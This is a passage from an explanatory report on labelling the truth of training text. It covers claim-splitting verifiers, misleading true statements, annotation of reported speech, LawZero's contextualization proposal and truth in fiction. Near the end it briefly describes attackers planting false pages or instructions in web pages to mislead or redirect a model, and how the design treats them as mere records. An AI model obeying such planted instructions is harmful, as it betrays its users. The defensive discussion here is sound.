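They tested the trade-off by joining between one and nine sentences from chatbot answers and having GPT-4o split the result into a set number of claims. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when texts are missed or wrongly flagged. For single sentences, F1 was 0.94 without splitting and 0.85 with nine claims. For nine sentences, it was 0.62 without splitting, 0.73 with six claims, and 0.62 again with nine.

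Another of their tests is less convincing. They lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the sentences that came before them but kept the original labels, which might be wrong for the longer texts if an added sentence lacked support. MiniCheck's accuracy on unsplit text fell from 80.0% to 55.5%. Splitting then did better, but by at most one point.

#### Errors that splitting introduces

Hu and colleagues also looked at cases where the verifier was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting. They found omissions, ambiguous claims, over-splitting and altered meaning, largely the same failures that Mitra and colleagues test for. The omissions included relationships such as cause or contrast. Splitting with VeriScore's prompt also left out a whole sentence about what a Russian fighter jet's success would depend on.

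FActScore's prompt tended to split too much, and VeriScore's tended to leave things out. Asking the splitting model to look for these errors and try again helped. On the ChatGPT answers, accuracy with FActScore's prompt and GPT-4o-mini rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result without splitting. On political claims, it rose by only half a percentage point.

More recent systems may make fewer serious errors. Researchers inspected 120 segments split by *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, and found problems in 11, mostly minor. Correcting the flawed splits by hand barely changed the scores.

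#### Evidence for each claim

A verifier also needs evidence matched to each smaller claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared splitting with and without matching evidence. On one dataset, F1 rose by about 0.06 when each claim had its own evidence, but hardly changed when every claim had the evidence for the whole text. On another dataset, adding noisy claims with no evidence of their own lowered F1 by about 0.07.

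This seems to explain part of the disagreement. If a news report about the Arden bridge's opening doesn't mention its length, a verifier that reads only that report will reject a true claim about the length. Splitting won't help until the verifier has a source that gives the length, such as the engineering survey.

#### Combining the verdicts

Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, trained a small model to split text and rewarded it for claims that were complete, faithful to the original and distinct from one another. The model did very well by these measures, and the original text supported about 99% of its claims. But all seven verifiers Huang tested did worse on these claims than on unsplit text, and the best verifier's score fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Claims from GPT-4 helped three verifiers, hurt three and made no difference to one.

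Huang blames the rule that counted a text as supported only if every claim passed. Suppose a verifier judges 95% of claims correctly and its errors are independent. A wholly true text with ten claims would then pass only about 60% of the time, even if it was split perfectly.

This problem matters much less for a dataset that stores a label for each claim. In the same example, 95% of the stored labels would be correct. Experiments that score only the combined verdict can therefore understate how well splitting would work for truth labels.

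#### The size each verifier prefers

Lu and colleagues found that different verifiers are most confident at different claim sizes, so they trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim again. Its reward was the rise in the verifier's confidence, measured as the gap between the verifier's probabilities for "true" and "false".

For claims from the search assistant PerplexityAI that contained two or four facts, this raised accuracy by 0.12 on average. For claims from ChatGPT, it raised the verifier's confidence but hardly improved accuracy. In one test on ChatGPT claims with four facts each, accuracy was 65% with the trained program and 89% with an existing splitting prompt, although the verifier was slightly more confident with the trained program.

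Verifiers' confidence didn't always vary much with claim size. When a T5-based verifier could look up evidence, it was most confident on claims with four facts, but its confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all sizes. A project should probably choose a claim size by checking a sample of labels by hand rather than by using the verifier's confidence.

#### What the label is supposed to mean

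Experiments can also disagree because their labels measure different things. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had language models judge answers against a reference answer and label them supported, partially supported or unsupported. A judge could assess the answer as a whole, or split the answer, the reference or both. Judges that split the reference checked that the answer covered every part of it.

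Zhang used 200 questions from each of three existing datasets. For TruthfulQA, the wrong answers were mostly common misconceptions. For ASQA, where one question can have several correct answers, Zhang made "partially supported" answers by keeping only half of the correct ones. The accuracies of two of the judges, in percent, were:

| What the judge did | ASQA, GPT-4.1 | ASQA, Opus 4.6 | TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | TruthfulQA, Opus 4.6 |
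|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 56.5 | 77.8 | 97.8 | 97.5 |
| Assessed the whole | 72.0 | 85.0 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Split the reference | 93.3 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Split both | 80.3 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

A list of the claims in an answer doesn't show what the answer leaves out, and every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. On ASQA, GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference.

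Zhang then relabelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but incomplete. One gave only the date the US states ratified the 13th Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage through Congress. With the new labels, splitting the answer worked best for every judge and splitting the reference worked worst, though splitting the answer beat assessing the whole by only one or two answers.

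A truth label is closer to Zhang's second standard, since a true sentence is still true even if its author could have said more. The ASQA result is therefore weak evidence against labelling claims. Splitting the answer did about as well as assessing the whole, or slightly better, on misconceptions, which are the errors truth labels are mainly meant to catch.

### How trivial claims inflate a score

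The opening Arden sentence goes from 0.5 to 0.75 when a splitter adds "The Arden bridge exists" and "The Arden bridge has a length". In general, adding m trivial truths to a text with t true claims out of n changes the score to

(t + m) / (n + m)

which approaches 1 as m grows. With ten trivial truths, the Arden sentence would score 11/12, or about 0.92, and the bridge would still be 300 metres long.

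Wanner and colleagues measured splitting methods by the number of claims per text that the original sentences support, and their own method scored highest, at 42.3. But, as Huang points out, a model could score very high on this measure by paraphrasing the same claim over and over.

Huang's alternative is to group claims that follow from one another and calculate

−Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Two distinct claims score log 2, or about 0.69. If the splitter repeats the claim about the opening date twice more, one group has three of the four claims, and the score falls to about 0.56. The share of true claims, meanwhile, rises to 0.75. This makes the repetition visible, but the measure is no use by itself. One small model in Huang's tests scored far higher than any other, and the original text supported only 11% of its claims.

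Another remedy is to remove the padding before counting. Hu and colleagues describe a filter called CORE, which keeps only a key set of claims. According to Lu and colleagues, the underlying measure compares each claim with stock statements such as "the topic exists" or "the topic is a person". A claim that follows easily from one of these carries little information. This should filter out "The Arden bridge exists", but somebody has to write stock statements for each kind of subject.

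A project could also give each claim a weight. *A Theory of Partial Truth for Scientific Statements* (2026) treats a set of statements with one false member as false by ordinary logic, but also measures how much of it is accurate, with weights for how relevant each part is to a given problem. For truth labels, the score could be

(sum of the weights of the true claims) / (sum of all the weights)

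If the two trivial claims have a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1, the Arden sentence scores 0.5 again. An engineer who gives the length three times the weight of the date would score it 0.25. The drawback is that a text can get a perfect score despite a false claim if that claim has a weight of 0.

These remedies are all for scores that combine several claims. Inflation is much less of a problem if a dataset attaches each label to words in the original text, because the words "The Arden bridge exists" don't appear there and so can't be labeled.

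### True claims that mislead together

A text can also mislead even if every claim in it is true. Suppose a council's web page says that the Arden bridge passed its safety inspection in May. The bridge did pass, but it failed another inspection in June and the council closed it. The sentence should be labelled "true", but it may lead a reader to think the bridge is open.

*Beware of deception* (2023) calls this sort of statement a half-truth, meaning one that is partly true but intentionally leaves out details that would significantly change its meaning. The definition includes technically true statements. Fact-checkers use their middle ratings partly for half-truths, which is one reason those ratings are hard to use as truth labels.

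Intention is hard for an annotator to judge, though. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) gives a definition of withholding information by the computer scientist Chiaki Sakama and colleagues. One person withholds information from another if they believe that something is false, don't say so, and intend the other person to believe it. A reader of the council's page can't tell whether its author was hiding the June inspection or hadn't updated the page since May. The effect on readers is the same, so "misleading" is a more practical label than "deceptive".

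#### Order and implied cause

Suppose Arden's chief engineer resigned in January 1950 to move abroad, and a fire damaged the Arden bridge that summer. Someone writes: "Fire damaged the Arden bridge in 1950. The chief engineer resigned." Both sentences are true, but most readers would conclude that the engineer resigned because of the fire. Splitting the text into separate claims makes this false implication harder to notice, because neither claim mentions a cause.

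*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces a large test built from texts like this. It starts with 1,303 accurate summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini listed the events in each summary, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary in the shuffled order. In one example, a woman's outing with another man seems to provoke her partner's violence, although the violence came first.

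The researchers then measured how often each checking method scored an accurate summary above a misleading one. Guessing would give 50%, and FActScore's method got 50.5%. GPT-4o-mini, when it judged the text as a whole, got 64.2%, but only 58.6% when very few events were out of order.

Their own method, DoveScore, keeps the splitting and adds a check on order. It sorts the claims into events and descriptions and calculates

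α × (share of events that are true) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions that are true)

where α is the share of claims that are events. The order score is 1 minus the share of pairs of events that are in the wrong order. Take a text with three events and one description, all true, but with one of the three pairs of events reversed. It scores 0.75 × 1 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, where a plain count of true claims would give 1. DoveScore reached 65.3%, which is a big improvement on FActScore but about the same as asking GPT-4o-mini to judge the whole text.

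The test may overstate how much careful splitting misses. The model that wrote the shuffled summaries was told that each event happened after the previous ones. Some summaries may therefore state the false order explicitly, with words like "then" or "afterwards", and a careful annotator could extract that as a false claim. The test also used models that are now old, and current ones might do better.

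#### Implicature

A single true sentence can mislead. "The Arden bridge has had no serious accidents this year" suggests that it had some in earlier years. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of suggestion an *implicature*, something a speaker communicates without stating. Readers assume that a writer will give the relevant information, so they expect a writer who knew the bridge had never had a serious accident to say so.

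The suggestion, or implicature, isn't part of what the sentence states. The author could add "or in any other year" without contradicting the sentence, whereas adding "but it had one in March" would contradict it. If the bridge has never had a serious accident, the sentence is true and the implicature is false.

Splitting systems will probably miss this. Wanner and colleagues compared prompts for splitting a sentence into facts or claims, and none of them includes an instruction to list what the sentence suggests. One also forbids adding information that isn't in the sentence. That is a sensible defence against fabricated claims, but it excludes implicatures too. Like human readers, language models can draw false conclusions from accurate posts, as *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes.

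### Whether a second label on the passage helps

An obvious fix is to keep the labels on the claims and add one to the whole passage, such as "misleading" or "not misleading". The claim labels stay correct, and the council's page as a whole is labelled misleading. Control tokens and preference training could use the extra label fairly easily, because a control token can go before a whole passage and a preference between two responses already covers everything in them. Loss masking would be less useful, because a misleading passage may have no false words to mask.

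It is less clear that anyone could assign the label reliably. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2% in the tests by Zheng and colleagues when it judged whole texts and was given the source. People did much better in a check of 200 shuffled summaries, judging that at least 96% at every level of difficulty differed in meaning from the original. But they compared each one with an accurate summary. An annotator who finds the council's page on the web has no such summary, and would have to already know about the June inspection or look it up.

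Omissions are especially hard to label because every text leaves out almost everything. An annotator can only call an omission a fault if they know what the text should have included. For the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), experts list the assertions that a good answer about an office document should make, and three language models check whether an answer makes them. This works because each answer responds to a particular question about a particular file. Most web pages don't answer a particular question, so there is no obvious list to check them against.

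A list can also be too strict. When Zhang tested judges on complete answers written by language models, the judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38%. Some of those answers were missing something, but a model wouldn't learn much about misleading text from a label that applies to most ordinary text.

A better version of the second label would include the false conclusion itself. The annotator writes down what a typical reader would wrongly conclude, and labels that as a claim:

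| What the label covers | Claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the passage | The Arden bridge passed its inspection in May. | True |
| Implied by the passage | The Arden bridge is open. | False |

The annotator can then check the implied claim like any other. A passage counts as misleading only if it implies something false, so harmless omissions don't matter. Two annotators who disagree can at least see whether they disagree about the bridge or about what readers would conclude. The dataset has to mark the claim as implied, or it would attribute to the author something they never wrote.

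This takes more work than a simple "misleading" label, and annotators will sometimes disagree about what a typical reader would conclude. It probably makes sense only for passages where somebody has already noticed a problem. For those passages, *Beware of deception* suggests the alternative of editing a half-truth into a truthful statement. Adding a sentence about the June inspection would be enough for the council's page, but the training text would then no longer be what the council wrote.

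## Labelling quotations and reported claims

A text can contain a false claim without its author getting anything wrong, if the author is only reporting what somebody else said. The Arden passage has an example: "'It will fall within ten years,' the mayor told reporters." This sentence reports that the mayor said something, and it also repeats what the mayor said. The two claims need separate labels:

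| Words in the passage | Standalone claim | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | The mayor told reporters that the Arden bridge would fall within ten years. | True |
| "It will fall within ten years" | The Arden bridge will fall within ten years of the mayor's remark. | False if the ten years are over, otherwise unknown |

We assumed that the mayor said this and that the bridge still stands, but the passage doesn't include the date of the remark. The prediction has failed if the mayor spoke in 1990, but if the remark is from last spring, we don't know yet whether it will come true.

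A report can also be false even if the claim it quotes is true, as when a newspaper invents a quotation in which the mayor correctly says that the bridge opened in 1932. Fact-checkers deal with the same distinction, and the dispute over Ben Carson's "anyone" was about the report, not Carson's opinion.

A project with one label per sentence should normally label the report. If it marks the sentence reporting the mayor's claim false because the bridge is still standing, a model trained with control tokens would learn to treat accurate journalism as false text. With loss masking, if the false quoted words get a weight of 0, the model gets less practice at quoting people who turned out to be wrong, which is a large part of writing history. A label on the quoted words is still useful, because the label on the report doesn't indicate whether the bridge is standing.

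Splitting adds another risk. A system that extracts "The Arden bridge will fall within ten years" but drops the attribution to the mayor turns an accurate report into a prediction that the author never made.

Quotation marks also raise the standard of accuracy. If the mayor's actual words were "It'll be down in a decade", the direct quotation is wrong, but "The mayor said that the bridge would fall within ten years" is still true. Annotators need a rule for how close the wording has to be. (They also need a different approach for a character's words in a novel, since nobody really said them.)

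### How certain each source is

Linguists have annotated reported claims for many years. In *FactBank 1.0* (2009), Saurí and Pustejovsky labelled the events in 208 news documents, which contain more than 77,000 tokens. *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) describes three steps. Annotators find the words that introduce a source, such as "said", then identify the sources, and then record how certain each source is about each event.

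The unit is an event, which is smaller than most sentences. The mayor's sentence has two, the telling and the falling. Each event can have several values, one per source. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) sets out the labels, which combine a degree of certainty with a plus or minus:

| | Certain | Probable | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| It happened, or will | CT+ | PR+ | PS+ |
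| It didn't, or won't | CT− | PR− | PS− |

A seventh label, Uu, is for a source that doesn't commit either way. In the mayor's sentence, the author is certain that the mayor made the prediction (CT+). The mayor sounds certain that the fall will happen (CT+), but the author only reports the prediction, so the author's label for the fall is Uu.

The label still depends on the annotation rules. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025), which tries to get language models to do this kind of annotation and calls it a hard problem, instructs them to label future events as unknown unless the text indicates a probability. Under that rule, the mayor's own value for the predicted fall would be unknown too, however confident the mayor sounded.

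None of these values is a truth label. "Is 400 metres long" is false, but it gets CT+ for the Arden passage's author, who states it flatly. FactBank's annotators worked from the text alone and were told to ignore anything they knew about the events. That probably made it easier to agree, and they reached a kappa of 0.81.

*MAVEN-Fact* (2024), a larger dataset with the same family of labels, reports even higher agreement. Its 47 annotators also judged events only from the text and used Uu when the text didn't settle the matter. For events that the text presented as possible or as certainly not happening, they had to mark the words that supported their choice. When two groups labelled the same 100 documents, they agreed 96.1% of the time. This raw percentage includes agreement by chance, which could be considerable if the documents present most events as facts.

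Agreement on truth was much lower among the professional fact-checkers who rated news articles and among CommonClaim's annotators. The texts and measures differ, but it does seem much easier to agree on who is claiming something than on whether it is true.

Agreement falls once readers can use their own judgement. *An Annotation Scheme* describes how de Marneffe and colleagues (2012) asked ordinary readers whether they believed that events in FactBank had happened or would happen. The researchers collected ten judgements for each of 642 events. The answers varied with context as well as with the wording that FactBank's rules use. For example, a newspaper that reports a company's claim of higher profits hasn't committed itself to the claim, so the author's value is Uu. But whether a reader concludes that profits rose will depend on whether they trust the company on such matters.

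FactBank's values describe what a text commits its author to, while de Marneffe's describe what readers take from it. A labelling project needs values like FactBank's to work out which claims an author is responsible for, and then has to check separately whether those claims are true.

### What "know", "claim" and "deny" change

Much of the information about who is committed to what comes from the verb. As *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017) explains, a verb that introduces a new source sets two values at once, one for that source and one for the author of the text. Here are some examples for the claim that the bridge is unsafe:

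| Sentence | Mayor | Author |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor knows that the bridge is unsafe. | CT+ | CT+ |
| The mayor doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. | Uu | CT+ |
| The mayor claims that the bridge is unsafe. | CT+ | Uu |
| The mayor suspects that the bridge is unsafe. | PR+ | Uu |
| The mayor denies that the bridge is unsafe. | CT− | Uu |

With "know", the author vouches for the claim, even when the sentence is negative. If the bridge is in fact safe, an annotator can't label "The mayor knows that the bridge is unsafe" true, whatever the mayor believes. With "claim", the sentence is true as long as the mayor made the claim. ("Claims" also hints that the author has doubts, but a hint of that kind is an implicature and doesn't affect the label.)

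Labels on claims reported with "deny" are easy to misinterpret. Suppose the mayor correctly denies that the bridge is unsafe, and an annotator marks the words "the bridge is unsafe" as false. The label is correct, but a program that measures people's reliability by counting false labels inside reports would count it as an error by the mayor. Writing out what the mayor asserted, "The bridge is not unsafe", and labelling that is safer.

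The French lexicon paper also describes DeFacto, a program by Saurí and Pustejovsky that records a time with each value. This would help when people change their minds. If a mayor called the bridge safe in April and unsafe in June, DeFacto could keep both values.

Reports can also contain other reports. Take the sentence "The *Courier* wrote that the mayor had denied that the chief engineer called the bridge unsafe." It has three reporting verbs and four claims to check:

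1. The *Courier* wrote this.
2. The mayor denied that the engineer called the bridge unsafe.
3. The engineer called the bridge unsafe.
4. The bridge is unsafe.

An annotator can check the *Courier* claim by finding the article. Checking the mayor's denial might require a recording, the engineer's remark a witness, and the state of the bridge an inspection. Each claim can be true or false independently of the others, except where the facts of the case rule out a combination. FactBank records such chains by nesting the sources, so a value can belong to the engineer according to the mayor according to the *Courier*. If each report in a chain of three is accurate 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is accurate about 86% of the time.

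### LawZero's contextualization

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded in 2025 by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes to treat almost all training text as reports. Its planned system, the Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals of its own. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue against training such a system on ordinary text, partly because much of what people write is false. People also write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that learns to continue their text also learns how they pursue their goals.

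Both problems become smaller if the data records that somebody made a statement. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. LawZero calls the conversion *contextualization*. (In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), a talk from the previous year, Bengio called it a "truthification pipeline".)

The theoretical paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) starts from the idea of a valid statement, which asserts a property of the world that is either true or false. "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" is valid, though nobody knows yet whether it is true. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" are not valid, but they become valid with added context, as in "Yoshua said 'Hello!'" and "Yoshua prefers red."

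Contextualization turns raw text into valid statements, and marks each resulting record as one of two kinds:

- A *factual observation* is a directly measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement.
- A *communication act* records that a named agent said or wrote something. It comes with metadata giving the source, the venue and the time.

The wording of each record must show which kind it is, so that the model can always tell the kinds apart. Anything that isn't a direct measurement, a computation or a proof is classified as a communication act by default. This applies to respectable sources too. In the talk, Bengio put the claims in scientific papers in the same category as tweets.

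The paper's example of a record in factual form is "The Earth orbits the Sun." Its example of a communication act is a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true because the FAQ did state this. The claim itself is a separate question, and the model should give it a negligible probability because it doesn't fit with the rest of the data.

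Material about the Arden bridge might look like this after contextualization:

| Raw material | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| An instrument's reading | The Arden bridge measured 300 metres on 4 June 2024. | Factual observation |
| A web page | A page on a travel site, collected on 3 May 2026, stated: "The Arden bridge opened in 1932 and is 400 metres long." | Communication act |
| A comment under the page | A user of the site wrote on 5 May 2026: "Lovely photos!" | Communication act |

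All three records are true, even though the travel site gave the wrong length. In Trott's scheme, some text would carry a "false" label, but a contextualized dataset is supposed to contain only true records. Nobody has to check the bridge's length before training, or decide how to handle a sentence that is partly true.

### Inferring whether a reported claim is true

A model that learned only who said what would be of limited use, since people want to know about the bridge itself. LawZero therefore treats the truth of each reported claim as a *latent variable*, which the model has to infer because the data doesn't show it directly.

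The main component is a Predictor, which takes a statement y and some context x and gives a probability that y is true. Training pushes it towards

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where Dₙ is the dataset of n records and P₀ is a broad starting estimate from before the model has seen any of them. Another model, the Explainer, suggests statements that might account for a record. For a page that gives the bridge's length as 400 metres, it might suggest that the author copied a guidebook. One suggestion is compulsory. Whenever a communication act asserts a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the possible explanations, and the Predictor has to give it a probability. This means that the model practises judging claims even on subjects such as history, where the data consists almost entirely of what people have said.

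A simplified calculation shows how this could work. By Bayes' rule, when a source asserts a claim, the odds that it is true are multiplied by

(probability that the source would say this if it were true) / (probability that it would say this if it were false)

Suppose the probability that the bridge is 400 metres long starts at 50%. A guidebook gives that length, which it would do with probability 0.6 if the figure were right and 0.1 if it were wrong. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, and the probability rises to about 86%. Nine websites then copy the guidebook. They would have copied it whether or not the figure was right, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays the same. An engineering survey then gives 300 metres. If the probability of that result was 0.001 if the bridge is 400 metres long and 0.5 otherwise, the probability that it is 400 metres long falls to about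 1%.

If a model wrongly treated the nine websites as independent sources, it would multiply the odds by 6 ten times, to about 60 million to one, and even the survey would hardly matter. So the method depends heavily on working out which sources copied others and which are reliable, and the metadata is partly meant to help with this.

For the same reason, repeating a claim shouldn't make the model more likely to treat it as true. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary model would learn to repeat the claim, and each extra copy would make the problem worse. With contextualized data, the model would mostly learn about the people who write such texts from the extra copies. Bengio made the same argument in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. A shared false belief explains the flat-Earth texts better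 than a flat Earth does, because it also fits everything else we know about the planet.

After training, a user could phrase a question as a communication act ("would somebody write this?") and get roughly the answer a present-day language model would give. The user could also phrase it as a factual question and get the probability that the statement is true. Probabilities near 1 could then be reported as "true", those near 0 as "false", and the rest as "unknown".

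Bengio and colleagues also define overconfidence. For a small number ρ, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 while the ideal value Pₙ is below 1 − ρ, or makes the equivalent mistake near zero. With ρ = 0.1, it would fail by giving a probability of 96% where the evidence supports only 85%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges on Pₙ, which is most of what needs to be shown. Even Pₙ can be wrong if the data is misleading.

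### Where a reported claim begins and ends

The paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. It leaves much of the difficulty unresolved, including the choice of unit.

A communication act can contain any amount of text, so a whole web page could be one record. However, the compulsory latent variable is the truth of the claim the record asserts, and somebody or something has to decide what that claim is. If it is everything on a long page, the variable will nearly always be false. For the opening Arden sentence, the variable would be false because the sentence gives the wrong length for the bridge, and the model would learn nothing from it about the date. Each latent variable therefore needs to cover a claim about as small as one an annotator would label. A valid statement also has to be either true or false, so "It is 400 metres long" would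 need the name of the bridge.

In LawZero's design, the Explainer can suggest statements besides the compulsory one, so it might learn to split the claims by itself. That would greatly reduce annotation, but a language model would then choose the units during training, with the problems of omission and over-splitting that researchers have found in decomposition systems.

This is harder when the text reports what someone else said. If the travel site's page includes the mayor's prediction, the record is that the page stated that the mayor said the bridge would fall. The page itself asserts only that the mayor said so, and the requirement would have to apply a second time to cover the prediction.

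It isn't always clear where reported speech ends. In "The bridge is unsafe, according to the mayor. Two of its cables have snapped," the second sentence could be the mayor's claim or the author's. If the mayor is much less reliable than the author, the model should give the claim a lower probability if it is the mayor's.

Annotators can mark such boundaries. *Provenance for Linguistic Corpora Through Nanopublications* (2020) describes PARC, a collection of newspaper articles in which annotators marked the tokens of each report as source, cue or content. In the mayor's sentence, "the mayor" is the source, "told" is the cue, and the words in quotation marks are the content. This scheme would work well for quotations, but any scheme would require a judgement call on the two sentences about the cables.

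### Which statements earn factual form

Almost all text can become a communication act without being checked. The few records in factual form need careful checking, because the formula for Pₙ treats the whole dataset as true. A statement in factual form therefore has a probability of 1, and no evidence can lower it. If "The Arden bridge is 400 metres long" got into the dataset in factual form by mistake, an ideal Predictor would have to find another explanation for the survey's different figure.

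The paper's own example, "The Earth orbits the Sun", doesn't obviously meet its rule about measurements, computations and proofs. People inferred it from centuries of observations and haven't measured it directly, as one measures a bridge. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues treat communicated scientific theories as communication acts, so that the model doesn't have to accept the current consensus. They also allow the designers to give some scientific statements a factual meaning, so in practice somebody would have to list those statements.

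In the interview, the host Rob Wiblin suggested that an early version might do this by having language models pick out statements that 99.9% of people would agree with, with some human oversight. Bengio replied that this was the plan. Labelling statements this way would be cheap, and most of them are surely true. But most people believe some popular misconceptions, like the one about camels' humps in CommonClaim. A 99.9% threshold is far stricter than relying on two annotators, as CommonClaim did, so fewer errors would get through, but any that did would be assigned a probability of 1.

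Measurements can also be hard to classify. A survey team's figure usually reaches a dataset through a document that somebody typed, so it could be labelled as either a direct measurement or a claim in a report. According to the paper, observations from medical studies and replicated experiments should count as factual. Labelling a doubtful figure as a communication act loses little, because the model can still learn that surveyors are nearly always right.

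### When the source is unclear

A communication act needs a named agent, a venue and a time, but many web pages have no author or date. After the 2025 talk, an audience member asked how the method would handle internet text that is hard to call true or false. Bengio answered that one can record that the statement was on a particular website on a particular date. The software that collects the page has both details, so this is nearly always possible.

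The collection date and website name also give rather little information. The text could have been written years before it was collected, which matters for a claim like "The bridge is closed." A website's name, like a publisher's, is a poor guide to reliability if many people write for it.

Bengio and colleagues accept that contextualization will sometimes produce wrong records. They propose checks that flag suspicious records, and want the model to be less certain or to decline to answer where safety is at stake. That seems reasonable for scattered errors, but it would help less with systematic ones, such as those made by a program that always takes the first name on a page to be the author's.

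Someone could also publish false pages to mislead the model, or write instructions into a page in the hope that the model will obey them. Bengio and colleagues reply that a planted claim is only evidence that some source wrote it, and has to compete with other explanations. Likewise, an instruction in a web page becomes a record that the page contained an instruction. They don't think this rules out attacks on the contextualization software itself. Bengio added in the talk that the developers would have to secure the pipeline and make sure that text came from the page named as its source.

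### Opinions and the meaning of "true"

Another objection is that a dataset that labelled "Torture is wrong" would have to take sides on whether moral judgements have truth values. According to the paper, a record that a particular person said it avoids this problem, because everyone can agree on that record whatever their view of moral judgements. The paper doesn't guarantee that the model will find moral truths, if there are any, and it limits its claims about accuracy to statements that have a truth value.

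This works for the records. But the compulsory latent variable applies when somebody asserts a claim about the world, so the software still has to decide whether "Red is the best color" is such a claim. If it treats the remark as one, the model has to estimate the probability of something that may have no truth value. CommonClaim's annotators had trouble with the same choice between "unknown" and "neither", but here a mistake would affect only one of the model's hypotheses and leave the data correct.

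The most serious doubt may be whether the factual form will keep its meaning. Because it will be rare in the data outside mathematics and science, the model could learn to treat "X is true" as something like "well-informed people say X". The two agree on nearly every claim but differ on shared misconceptions, where truth labels should help most.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a distorted meaning would explain the data less well. A single fact about a bridge explains what is written on the plaque, in the newspaper and in the survey, in any language or paraphrase, while a distorted version would not fit some of them. This is a decent argument against wild distortions, but a subtle distortion might fit almost as well. In the talk, Bengio couldn't completely rule out that the meaning would drift, and suggested designing tests for it. The paper lists several, such as asking about the same claim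 in both forms, in paraphrase and in translation, and checking whether the answers are consistent.

LawZero has not yet published results from such tests. The July paper leaves testing contextualization to future work. One experiment it suggests is to train an ordinary pretrained model further on contextualized data, which would take much less compute than training from scratch, as the full design requires. The experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page is about whether language models can detect changes to their internal activity, but the page omits the July paper, so it may not be a complete list. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. For now, the closest evidence comes from simpler experiments in which researchers tagged ordinary training text with its source.

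## Labelling fiction, hypotheticals and sarcasm

Often nobody is asserting the words in a novel, a supposition or a sarcastic remark. This differs from a newspaper quoting a mayor's prediction, because the mayor did assert it. A novelist who writes "The bridge walked across the river that night" isn't telling anyone how bridges behave, even though the sentence has much the same grammar as "The Arden bridge opened in 1932". An annotator who labels the novelist's sentence "false" is right that no bridge walked, but treats the sentence as the novelist's mistake.

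The amount of text an annotator needs varies a lot. A supposition usually has an "if" in the same sentence. A page from the middle of a novel can look just like a page from a memoir, so the annotator may need the cover or the catalogue entry. With sarcasm, even the whole document may not be enough, because the clue may be something only the author's friends know.

### What can be true about a novel

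"Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective" sounds true, although no such person existed. One explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) is that the sentence is short for "In the Holmes stories, Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective". A claim can be true in a story without being true of the real world, and the other way round:

| Claim | In the Holmes stories | In the real world |
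|---|---|---|
| Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street. | True | Not true |
| London is the capital of Great Britain. | True | True |
| Arthur Conan Doyle created Holmes. | Not true | True |

The claim about Conan Doyle concerns the books. Books are part of the real world, so an annotator can check claims about them as usual.

The right label for "Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street" depends on where the sentence appears. In an encyclopedia article about Holmes, the annotator can add the implied "In the Holmes stories" and label the claim true. In a history of real detectives, it would be false. In the stories, nobody is asserting it, so neither label fits.

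### Lewis's account of truth in fiction

A story doesn't state everything that is true in it. Holmes presumably has a liver, although Conan Doyle never mentions one. The best-known account of such cases comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, used possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. In some of them, somebody tells the Holmes stories as known fact. Lewis's first version of the rule is roughly this:

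Whether "In fiction F, A" is true depends on the worlds where people tell F as known fact. The sentence is true if at least one of those worlds where A is true differs less from our world than every one where A is not true.

Holmes has a liver in the stories, because not having one would be a needless departure from our world, but they leave open whether it is average-sized.

The main objection is that this brings too much into the story. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by climbing down a bell-rope. Many readers think the snake is a Russell's viper. But a Russell's viper isn't a constrictor and couldn't have climbed the rope, as Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) explains, citing Lewis. The worlds closest to ours contain ordinary vipers, so on this rule Holmes got the case wrong, which is clearly not how the story goes. (The Stanford article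 calls the viper a constrictor, a slip that a single "true" label on the whole article would miss.)

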